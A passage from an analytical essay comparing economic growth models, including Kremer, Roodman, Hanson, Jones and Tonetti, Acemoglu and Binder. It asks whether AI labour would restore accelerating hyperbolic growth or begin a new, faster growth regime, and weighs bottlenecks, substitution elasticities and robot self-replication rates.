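In the most recent re-examination of the population record, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted curves to estimates of world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023. In these fits, growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then gradually sped up, and became much faster around 1700. Yakovenko calls the growth after 1700 "hyperbolic" and stresses that von Foerster was wrong to assume such growth for all of human history.

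This seems to contradict Kremer, but the equation for the earlier period is close to Kremer's:

growth rate of population = 1/T + P/C

T and C are constants. The first term is a fixed growth rate, and the second rises in proportion to population, as in Kremer's model. While population was small, the fixed term accounted for most of the growth rate, so growth looked exponential. As population increased, the second term's share grew. Without the break around 1700, this curve would still have reached infinity, but not until the year 3130.

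The constants changed around 1700, when T fell from 2,800 to 593 years and C fell to about a quarter of its earlier value. At the population of the time, about 580 million, this raises growth from 0.09% to 0.39% a year. It also raises the effect of each additional billion people from 0.09 to 0.38 percentage points of growth, so Kremer's existing feedback loop suddenly became about four times as strong.

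Yakovenko attributes the break to the industrial revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, and notes that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. But a larger population burns more fuel whatever caused it to grow, so this is weak evidence about causes. The timing is also a problem, because Garfinkel, who takes the energy explanation seriously, says that coal didn't matter much until the nineteenth century. Growth in the preceding centuries must have come from something else, such as new crops and wider trade.

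The exact date is also unreliable. Yakovenko fitted the size of the population, and a change in the growth rate takes decades to show up in the total. World population growth peaked in 1968, but the data depart from his curve only after 2000. His early figures are historical estimates like Kremer's, so they can't establish how much acceleration there was before 1700.

### What Roodman's model failed to predict

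Roodman looks for breaks more directly by comparing each GWP figure with simulations based only on earlier data. The 1820 figure of $741 billion was higher than 95% of the simulated outcomes. The 1870 and 1913 figures were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those simulations included the earlier rapid growth.

A single result at the 95th percentile is only weak evidence against a model, since a correct model should produce one about every 20 tries. But if Roodman's model were correct, the chance of three successive results above the 90th percentile among the 14 dates he tested would be only about 1 in 90. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern.

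Growth in the nineteenth century sped up more than the earlier strength of the feedback between people and ideas implied. This counts against the simplest form of the restored-loop view, in which that feedback alone produced the whole acceleration. If the new-regime view is right, we should expect a break of this kind. But it doesn't follow that growth was steady before the break, because Roodman compared the nineteenth century with his own model, not with a series of regimes.

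In the four observations since 1990, by contrast, GWP is low relative to the simulations. These results are less useful for choosing between the two views. In the model, higher output keeps raising the growth rate as it did when more output brought more people, so the model should predict too much growth if falling births broke that link. But it would also predict too much growth if an industrial transition had finished, or if the difficulty of finding new ideas had risen faster than before.

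According to Davidson, such models predict too much growth in income per person at the frontier from about 1900 and too much growth in GWP from about 1960. This order fits the fall in birth rates, which came first in the rich countries and later in much of the rest of the world. But it also fits a transition to industry that started in the rich countries, since that transition would have finished there first.

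The model allows for a lot of luck. When Roodman restarted it from 10,000 BCE, one of his first 20 simulated histories took off by 3000 BCE, while others still hadn't by 5000 CE. The timing of the industrial revolution and its start in one small part of the world are therefore not strong evidence against a loop. The evidence against one is that growth was too fast for the model three times in a row.

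### What happens when Kremer's parameters change

Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data. This can happen because acceleration depends on the exponent λ − βf being above zero, where λ is the return to research effort, β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and f is land's share of output.

Kremer derived λ and β from two facts. On his assumptions, modern growth implied λ/β = 2. In the historical record, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population, which implied an exponent of 1. With land's share at one third, these results require λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. Because Kremer used past hyperbolic growth to derive these values, they aren't separate evidence for it.

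Newer research puts λ/β at about one third instead of 2. This means that β is three times λ, and if land's share is still one third, the exponent is

λ − (3λ × 1/3) = 0

Population growth is then exponential for any value of λ, so the model cannot match the acceleration it was built to explain. But if land's share is 0.1, the exponent is 0.7λ and growth accelerates. Which result holds depends on how much land mattered in ancient economies, and Kremer had only rough evidence for that. He noted that landlords usually took less than half of the crop under sharecropping contracts, and that even very poor economies do some work that needs little land.

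The newer estimate casts more doubt on Kremer's explanation of the past than on the case that AI workers could accelerate growth. In an automated economy, the share of land and other resources would probably start far below one third, so growth could accelerate even if it didn't in farming economies.

Garfinkel also made a more intuitive objection by imagining the world of 10,000 BCE with today's population, all of them hunter-gatherers. If easy ideas come first, Kremer's theory implies that these people would soon innovate much faster than we do, since they would have billions of potential inventors and every easy discovery still ahead of them. Garfinkel admitted that this example stretches the theory unfairly, but it is hard to believe that a large population would be enough to produce such rapid innovation without writing, schools or cities.

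### Births or harder ideas?

Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration mainly to falling birth rates. He thinks ideas had been getting harder to find all along, with no sudden change around 1880, but that growth had accelerated anyway because higher output brought more people to look for them. Roodman likewise argues that growth can speed up while the returns to research fall. For example, making computer chips faster keeps getting more expensive, but the world can also afford to spend more on it than ever before.

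If ideas getting harder to find were the only cause of the plateau, the old link between output and population would still hold. With λ at 1 and land's share at 0.1, β would then have to reach 10 to end the acceleration, more than three times the modern estimate. In Kremer's illustration, the fall in births raises f from 0.1 to 0.7, which makes a β of 3 more than enough. Birth records also show that fertility fell, while nobody has shown that β rose in the late nineteenth century.

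This argument weakens if land's share was closer to one third. A β of 3 would then have prevented acceleration even with the old link to population intact, so the loop would have been too weak to explain the earlier acceleration. Falling births also could not have ended the acceleration by themselves, because growth would still be speeding up if β were only 1/2. The plateau requires both a broken link to population and ideas that get harder to find fairly fast.

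Neither of these explains well why growth has been so steady. In most growth models, a constant rate requires some parameter to have exactly the right value. If the value is slightly off, growth either explodes or fades away. Models in which growth depends on a rising number of researchers partly avoid this problem, but they produce steady growth only if that number grows at a constant rate. Davidson thought there was about a 75% chance that population growth was the ultimate source of the recent steady growth. He expects economic growth to slow as population growth does, unless AI prevents the slowdown.

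Davidson also considered a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which a larger economy attracts new firms that spread research more thinly. This keeps growth constant without relying on an exact coincidence. If such a mechanism were strong enough, it might keep growth constant even if AI systems did research. Davidson doubts the model because it requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, while many markets have become more concentrated. It also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity. But he thinks some other force could be holding growth steady in a similar way.

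Roodman finds steady growth harder to explain than accelerating growth and doesn't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer trend. The period of steady growth could also be a transition to slower growth.

### Both a loop and a structural change

Davidson thinks the feedback between people and ideas probably played an important part over the very long run, and that important structural changes also took place around the industrial revolution. Most research on very long-run growth emphasises the structural changes. Kremer also allowed for a structural change. When he left out the data after 1960, he could find a break in 1800, and he thought people might have become more productive inventors, either because society had changed or because one group of inventions had led to others.

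The evidence fits this combination better than either part alone. The isolated regions suggest that population affected technology, at least when populations were small. Roodman's results for the nineteenth century suggest that something besides the old feedback loop raised growth. The early population data are too poor to show how much of the acceleration before 1700 was real, so it remains uncertain how much the loop contributed. *a note on historical economic growth* calls the fit between past data and accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous, which seems fair for the record as a whole but too favorable for the period before 1700.

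The two causes are also hard to separate. As Roodman pointed out to Garfinkel, "technology" in growth models covers anything that raises output from the same inputs, including laws, institutions and customs. More people may mean more societies that try different arrangements and copy the ones that work. The loop could then have produced part of the structural change. Garfinkel doubts that institutions and culture accumulate in this way, and thinks they depend more on a society's structure than on its population.

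Under the combined position, AI could make growth accelerate, but this is less certain than the loop alone would suggest. AI workers could replace the link between output and population that falling births broke. They wouldn't automatically bring another change like the one that strengthened the loop in the industrial era, although the economy would keep the institutions and knowledge it gained then. If such changes caused much of the old acceleration, the historical record is a poor guide to how strongly growth would respond to more AI workers, and the case for acceleration has to rest mainly on how well AI workers can replace people.

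## How much work AI must take over before either view applies

AI workers can only replace people throughout the economy if they can do nearly everything people do. Several economists expect a long period in which AI does most tasks but not all. During that period, growth might neither keep accelerating nor jump to a much higher steady rate.

History supports the view that AI may only keep growth at its usual rate. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones's example that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Income per person in the United States still kept growing by about 2% a year. Electricity, engines and the internet also transformed the economy, and many such inventions automated parts of research. It may have taken all of them to keep growth at 2%, and AI could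 be the next in the series.

### Two tasks and a ceiling

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms increase their use of an input relative to another when that input's relative price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5 and computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 5% more computing per worker, so computing's share of their spending falls. Inputs are called complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, in which case the input that becomes relatively cheaper takes a growing share of spending.

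Suppose that output needs two equally important tasks, design and installation, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Total output is then

Y = 2 / (1/D + 1/I)

where D is the amount of design and I the amount of installation. Both start at 100, and then AI makes design nearly free.

| Design | Installation | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 |
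| 100,000 | 100 | 199.8 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 400 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

As D grows, 1/D approaches zero and output approaches 200, twice the amount of installation. If design doubles every year, output grows by 33% in the first year, which would look explosive on its own, but growth falls to 20% in the second year, 11% in the third and only 3% in the fifth.

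Designers can become installers, which raises the ceiling. If half the workforce were designers, moving all of them would double installation and raise the ceiling to 400. It couldn't rise further this way, because no designers would be left to move. The ceiling disappears when machines do the installation too. In the last row, both tasks have increased a thousandfold, and so has output.

### From two tasks to the whole economy

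*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, people do each task until it is automated, after which machines can do it instead. Machines are therefore perfect substitutes for workers within an automated task, but the tasks remain complements to each other.

Automation lets the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Let m be the share of tasks that machines do, L the number of workers and σ the elasticity between tasks. If machines are so plentiful that they no longer limit anything, then

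Y is proportional to L × (1 / (1 − m))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, automating half of the tasks that people still do raises this ceiling fourfold, as in the example with the designers.

Growth depends on whether machines become able to do every task. If automation stops before then, output approaches the ceiling, and growth falls back to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the ceiling keeps rising at a constant rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, yet growth is steady and labour still earns about two thirds of all income. This looks a lot like the twentieth century. But the result holds only if automation isn't too fast relative to investment and the machines don't improve.

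If machines eventually do every task, growth has no ceiling, and every improvement in technology raises the growth rate. If they also do all the research, output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time.

This assumes an elasticity of substitution below 1. If it were exactly 1, growth could explode even if humans still did some tasks, provided that machines did enough of the others. Current evidence suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Korinek put the present elasticity between them at no more than 1 and expect it to exceed 1 only once AI can do most of what workers do.

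### How weak are the weak links?

Jones calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links." In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to list essential tasks and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. People therefore earned 58% of the income for the 19% of tasks they still did, as we should expect if those tasks are the weak links.

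On individual tasks, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Both estimates are sensitive to assumptions. The 87% falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the measured advantage of machines over people almost disappears if automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated.

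Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks without limit at no cost. If s is the share of GDP that now pays for these tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% at the paper's preferred value of 0.3. The paper puts cognitive labour at one third of GDP. Making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% with 0.5 and by 238% with 0.75.

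These gains are small partly because the formula holds the output of every other task constant, which assumes that former cognitive workers don't take other jobs and nobody builds more machines. Suppose instead that cognitive workers are half the workforce and all move into the remaining human tasks, where they are as productive as the people already there. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain is then 48% instead of 19%. If investment also restores the old ratio of capital to output, output rises to 2.7 times its original level.

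The difference is even greater when AI does nearly everything. Suppose humans keep only tasks that now account for 5% of GDP. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Under their formula, the limit is 3.6 times today's output. If the whole workforce moved into these tasks, the limit would be nearly 50 times, which an economy growing by 30% a year would take about 15 years to reach. Fifty is too high because many people would be worse at the new work than those already doing it. But even with a permanent bottleneck, there could be a period of explosive growth.

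To trace the path to such a ceiling, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Pace of private business | Pace of the computer industry |
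| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Eventual outcome if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | about 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |
| Eventual outcome if 3% of tasks always stay human | 0.5% a year | growth falls back |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. The eventual 19% a year comes from the formula

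long-run growth rate = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, here 1% a year, and Φ is the combined strength of the feedback between ideas, automation and output. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and above 1 there is no steady rate because growth explodes. The new-regime view and the restored-loop view therefore lie on either side of a line that this estimate almost touches, and nobody can measure Φ that precisely.

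It would also be hard to tell from growth data whether people will always do some tasks. At the private-business pace, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all, or 97% of them.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. The pace of automation also matters. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13% by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because automation would come earlier than Jones considers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones thinks growth will not speed up until the vast majority of weak links are gone. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people must still decide which matrix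 to invert. This describes most past software well, but choosing the problem is also a task, and AI might learn to do it.

### A forecast of small effects

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, expects AI to add very little over the next decade. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a version of Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

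In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to raise productivity by about 0.55% and GDP by 1% to 1.5% over ten years, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026). He assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term. A 0.55% productivity gain from 5% of tasks implies an average cost saving of about 11% on those tasks.

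Both inputs could be much too low. Acemoglu took them from existing estimates of which tasks AI affects and how much it helps, so they leave out whatever later systems can do. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of these choices and estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's estimate of less than 0.1.

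But even very generous inputs don't give explosive growth. If AI took over 40% of all work and halved its cost, the formula would give a gain of 20%, or less than 2% a year over a decade. The formula is meant for small changes, and it leaves out the feedback through research and machine building that both views depend on. Acemoglu accepts that AI able to do nearly everything would be different. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", meaning AI as generally capable as people, and he doubts that AGI will arrive soon.

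### Do returns have to stay constant?

Samuel Hammond questions whether even full automation would make growth explode. He published his objection as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). Suppose machines and AI workers do everything, so that

Y = A × K^α

where K is the combined stock of machines and AI workers. If α is 1, doubling K doubles output. If α is even slightly below 1, doubling K less than doubles output, and with constant technology growth eventually stops. Hammond thinks forecasts of explosive growth depend on assuming that such diminishing returns never set in.

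He was responding to a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who don't need α to be 1 because more output also pays for more research. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if

α + r > 1

This is the acceleration condition λ > βf rewritten with r = λ/β and α = 1 − f. Erdil and Besiroglu take r = 0.32 from the study by Bloom and his colleagues, so α only has to be above 0.68.

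Suppose the economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research effort. If α is 0.95, the additional machines and workers multiply output by 1.93. Research eventually multiplies it by another 1.25, for a total of 2.41. Output has more than doubled, so it can pay for more than another doubling of these inputs. If α is 0.6, the total is only 1.89 and growth slows.

Hammond accepts the arithmetic but expects r to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. He points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth very little. The analogy is weak because an automated economy would build equipment along with its workers. Trammell and Korinek also compare robots to immigrants, but in their model wages return to their old level once there is enough capital for the larger workforce.

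Hammond's other example is a pizzeria that invests its revenue in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people get sick of pizza and want hamburgers, and better ways to make pizza don't necessarily help with those. So growing returns in one business don't add up to growing returns for the economy. But in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024), Besiroglu says that the estimate of about 0.3 is for the whole American economy. It therefore already reflects the fact that research has to move from one product to the next. Nobody knows whether it would still hold in an economy many times larger.

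On this narrow point, Erdil and Besiroglu have the better argument. Their condition for explosive growth is an inequality met with room to spare, so it doesn't require one exact value of α. But α is the combined output share of all inputs that can accumulate, and it stays high only if machines can do all the essential tasks. If they can't, α falls as machines become more plentiful, and the weak links, the tasks machines can't do, limit growth again.

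### What a bottleneck does to each view

In the restored-loop view, human tasks act like land, so the income from them counts towards f. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth accelerates as long as f is below one third. If people still do tasks that account for 10% of GWP, and we leave out land, f starts at 10% and growth accelerates. But if the elasticity is 0.5 and the amount of human work stays constant, the human share rises as automated tasks expand. The acceleration ends when that share reaches one third, which happens when output is only 3.3 times its starting level.

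Automation therefore has to keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough to hold their share down. In the constant-growth simulation by Aghion and colleagues, it is never fast enough. Labour's share stays at about two thirds, so the loop remains mostly open even though machines do almost every task.

In the new-regime view, complementarity determines whether and how quickly a new sector can take over. In Hanson's formula for combining two growth modes, the elasticity of substitution is 1 / (1 − a). His estimate of a for industry, 0.094, gives an elasticity of 1.10, just above the level at which farming could have held industry back forever. Because the elasticity is so close to that level, his fitted changeover takes centuries.

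With an elasticity of 0.5, a would be −1. If an AI sector started out the same size as the human economy and then grew a thousandfold relative to it, its weight in total growth would fall from 50% to 0.1%. With Hanson's value of a for industry, its weight would rise. A new regime therefore requires an AI sector that can operate without the human economy, much as farmers could feed themselves without hunting.

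Machine building might reach that point before the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which machines can build more machines without human help, but consumer goods and services still need people. The stock of machines grows very fast. But if people and machines are complements in making consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as human work becomes more productive. GWP includes investment, so it could rise quickly for a time while living standards rose more slowly.

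### Limits that might last

The cost of machines probably won't limit automation permanently. Even if a robot costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces and never gets cheaper, it will pay for itself once wages have risen tenfold, which takes about 116 years at 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do all work at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

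A preference for human workers could last longer. Hammond notes that machines can already pour coffee, yet baristas in Washington, DC, earned an average of $17.47 an hour plus tips. Customers with high incomes want a person to serve them. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as work in which people may stay in demand after full automation.

They also point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, which are now a tiny part of transport. Demand for human services could likewise continue without limiting the rest of the economy, as long as people are willing to buy other things too. If people instead insist on more human attention as they get richer, its share of spending will rise and measured growth will slow. For example, parents' demand for human teachers doesn't prevent robots from building chip factories, but it does limit the factories'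 share of the economy.

Hammond sees consumption as a further limit. A rich collector can own hundreds of cars but has only 24 hours a day to drive them. He argues that if the owners of AI systems spent all their income on more machines, production would exceed demand and profits would collapse. This limit would matter most once people had most of what they wanted, which could take incomes far above today's average. Investors might stop investing earlier if they expected demand to run out.

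Regulation could keep people in jobs that AI can do, such as judging or teaching. Hammond also doubts that existing institutions could survive 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. But China started from a low base and could copy methods that worked elsewhere, so it is a weak precedent for a frontier economy growing twice as fast. Davidson gives a stronger reply, that the incentives to remove such limits would be huge. Those incentives would not remove the bottlenecks created by tasks that machines are unable to do.

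Physical experiments may be the hardest limit to remove, because they restrict research even when AI does all the thinking. AI may be better at searching for ideas, but it can't change what the laws of physics allow. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants, which are limited by the laws of thermodynamics, became only modestly more efficient.

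In their model, superintelligent AI could still speed up physical technology by finding much better ways to improve it. Research has also become harder partly because a person can learn only a small part of what is already known, and AI might overcome that limit. Besiroglu's estimate of about 0.3 also supports the case for faster progress, since it comes from research that already had to wait for experiments. But laboratories and researchers grew together in the period it covers. If AI multiplied the researchers a thousandfold and the laboratories only tenfold, experiments would limit progress and the return to more researchers would fall well below 0.3. To prevent that fall, the economy would have to build laboratories nearly as fast as it adds AI researchers.

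## How fast growth would become

Roodman considers it reasonable to forecast that, without AI, world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, the world economy doubles about every 28 years. AI labour would make growth much faster on either view, but growth would keep speeding up if AI restored the old loop and would settle at a higher rate if AI began a new regime.

Suppose AI has already shortened the doubling time to one year. In a new regime, every later doubling also takes a year. In a restored loop with Roodman's B of 0.55, each doubling takes 0.683 times as long as the one before, so they take 12 months, then 8.2, then 5.6, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1 / (1 − 0.683), or about 3.2 years. An economy in the new regime grows about ninefold in that time.

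| Time since the start | Output in the new regime | Output in the restored loop | Next doubling in the restored loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 8.2 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 6.2 | 4.4 months |
| 2.5 years | 5.7 | 17 | 2.5 months |
| 3 years | 8 | 240 | 18 days |
| 3.1 years | 8.6 | about 1,600 | 6 days |

The two paths stay fairly close for two years, and nearly all of the gap opens in the last few months. Errors in the ancient data make little difference to this comparison. Roodman's alternative values for B, 0.49 and 0.62, would put the end date 3.5 or 2.9 years away. Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* gives a steeper illustration, in which successive doublings take five years, two years, one year and six months. If the doubling time halves at each step, B is 1, and an economy with a one-year doubling reaches its end date in two years. The larger uncertainty is whether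 any B from the human past applies to an economy of robots.

### Speeds from past growth modes

Hanson used past speed-ups to estimate how fast the economy would grow in a new regime. He assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones and divided the present doubling time by each of them. His preferred fit puts the doubling time of the industrial mode at 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, for example, so another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to about 1.3 weeks. His other model, the sum of four exponentials, starts from a doubling time of 15 years and splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps.

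| Past change | Speed-up, preferred fit | Next doubling time | Speed-up, sum of exponentials | Next doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains to hunting | 150 | 2.1 weeks | 150 | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 250 | 1.3 weeks | 270 | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 140 | 2.3 weeks | – | – |
| Farming to an unnamed mode | – | – | 15 | 1 year |
| The unnamed mode to industry | – | – | 4 | 4 years |

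The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. Yet the fastest projection in the table is about 160 times as fast as the slowest. Hanson called the result of the preferred fit "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on treating the industrial revolution as one step.

Even the preferred fit provides only three speed-ups from which to predict the next one. If speed-ups vary randomly around a typical factor, following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95% prediction range based on all three puts the next doubling time between about three days and eight weeks. But the size of animal brains isn't a measure of economic output, and without it only two speed-ups remain. The range based on those two runs from less than an hour to about 12 years, which is too wide to be useful. Both ranges are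 also calculated as if the growth rates of the past modes were known exactly.

The starting doubling time of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because growth has never been that fast. Hanson got almost the same figure, 6.4 years, from data up to 1900 alone, but that shows only that the fit is consistent. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Using 23 years for industry cuts its speed-up over farming from 140 times to about 39 times, and the three projections become five weeks, eight weeks and seven months.

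Hanson's published ranges have varied accordingly. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. In a 2008 article quoted by Econlib (2008), he started from a doubling time of 15 years and speed-ups of 60 to 250, and concluded that the economy would double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* adds an earlier mode, in which genomes doubled about every half billion years. Brains grew only about 15 times faster than genomes. A speed-up of 15 would shorten a doubling time of 6.3 years to about five months.

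There is also no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern, as *a note on historical economic growth* points out, though the note still accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess. Past speed-ups suggest that a new regime could be many times faster than the present one, but we can't infer from them whether its doubling time would be weeks, months or years.

Hanson got a much slower rate when he modelled the machines themselves. A comment on *Testing My Growth Model* quotes another of his papers, in which machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3% to 45% a year. At that rate, the economy would double about every 18 months rather than every two weeks.

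### How fast machines could copy themselves

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly factories, mines and power stations could build more of themselves if robots did all the work. It uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other.

A simple example of the method is an economy with 100 identical machines. In a year, one machine can either make 6 tonnes of steel or assemble 2 new machines, and each new machine needs 3 tonnes of steel. If 50 machines make steel, they produce 300 tonnes, just enough for the other 50 to assemble 100 machines. If 10 old machines wear out, the stock grows by 90, or 90% a year. Any other division of the work gives slower growth. With 80 machines making steel, for example, the other 20 could assemble only 40 machines, and most of the steel would go unused.

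The economy's self-reproduction rate is the fastest it could grow if all output went back into production. Binder calculated it for about 400 industries, using tables for 2017 and records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. In his calculation, robots and computer chips replace the workers, and the economy has to make them too. He assumed no other new technology.

The economy would then double roughly every year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building far more factories would also be pointless without people to work in them.

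The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Factories, machine tools and energy systems take much longer to reproduce, so they limit growth more. Binder's more detailed calculations give a doubling time of just over two years with factories running at their current hours, even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he expects.

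| Assumptions | Doubling time of physical output |
| --- | --- |
| Today's methods, all output reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | about 20 months |
| Moderate saving, with construction delays and costlier raw materials | about 2 years |
| Faster methods, all output reinvested | 4–8 months |

The faster methods need no new inventions. An automated factory needs no offices, canteens or payroll department. Its owners could also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years does most of its work after the economy has outgrown it.

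Older production methods would also speed up growth. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery than one in 2017. Once robots make labour cheap, the older design may allow faster growth. Binder calculates that the American economy's self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947 because industry kept replacing workers with expensive equipment.

Raw materials would not slow this growth much, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double. Production of advanced chips might also be hard to expand, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder doubts that chips would hold back the whole economy, since they are a small part of its capital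 and producers could start building more factories to offset the delay.

Better energy technology could remove much of the energy constraint on growth. Making any material takes a minimum amount of energy, as *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* explains, so a power system can't reproduce faster than it generates the energy to build a copy of itself. Binder designed a solar power system with very thin panels that last only a year. Including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After including the factories and transport behind it, he estimates that energy supply could double every ten days to a month. Energy alone doesn't rule out a speed close to Hanson's, but robots and chips have longer supply chains and could grow more slowly.

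These are doubling times for physical output, not growth rates of GWP. Suppose an automated industrial sector makes up a tenth of GWP and its output doubles every year. If its prices also halve every year, people keep spending a tenth of their money on it. The sector then adds about 10 percentage points a year to measured growth, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even though its output rises about a thousandfold in a decade. If prices fall more slowly, the sector's share of GWP and its contribution to growth both rise.

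Full automation is the other large assumption. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. If production doubled every year, it would reach that limit in just over four years.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables give good evidence on how fast industry could expand without workers but no information on whether AI will be able to replace those workers.

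### How quickly robot growth would speed up

Because Binder holds technology constant, his economy grows at a constant rate, as it would in a new growth regime. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also estimates how fast the growth rate would rise as robots became easier to make.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate a starting speed similar to Binder's, though their method is much rougher. American manufacturing uses about $2.10 of physical capital for every dollar of value it produces in a year. If all that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think highly capable AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

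Another estimate starts from how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that built the robot. To double the number of robots, the economy also has to double the number of factories, and building those in a few months would be very expensive. Allowing for this and for cheap AI management again brings the estimate to about a year.

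The growth rate then depends on how much work it takes to make a robot. If it takes half as much, the same robots can build twice as many new ones in a year. Industries tend to cut their costs as they produce more, so Davidson and Hadshar looked at how many times production must double before costs halve. For the economy as a whole, it must double about three times. The number ranges from two to ten in energy industries and is only 0.2 for computer chips. For robots, they expect it to be between one and five.

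We can convert these numbers into B if we count robots instead of GWP. Let N be the number of doublings of the robot stock it takes for the growth rate to double. Each doubling of the stock multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so N doublings multiply it by 2^(N×B). This equals 2 when B = 1/N.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | B | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh doubling | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
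| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 years | 9 hours | 2.0 years |
| 1.8 (Roodman's estimate for GWP) | 0.55 | 3.1 years | 8 days | 3.2 years |
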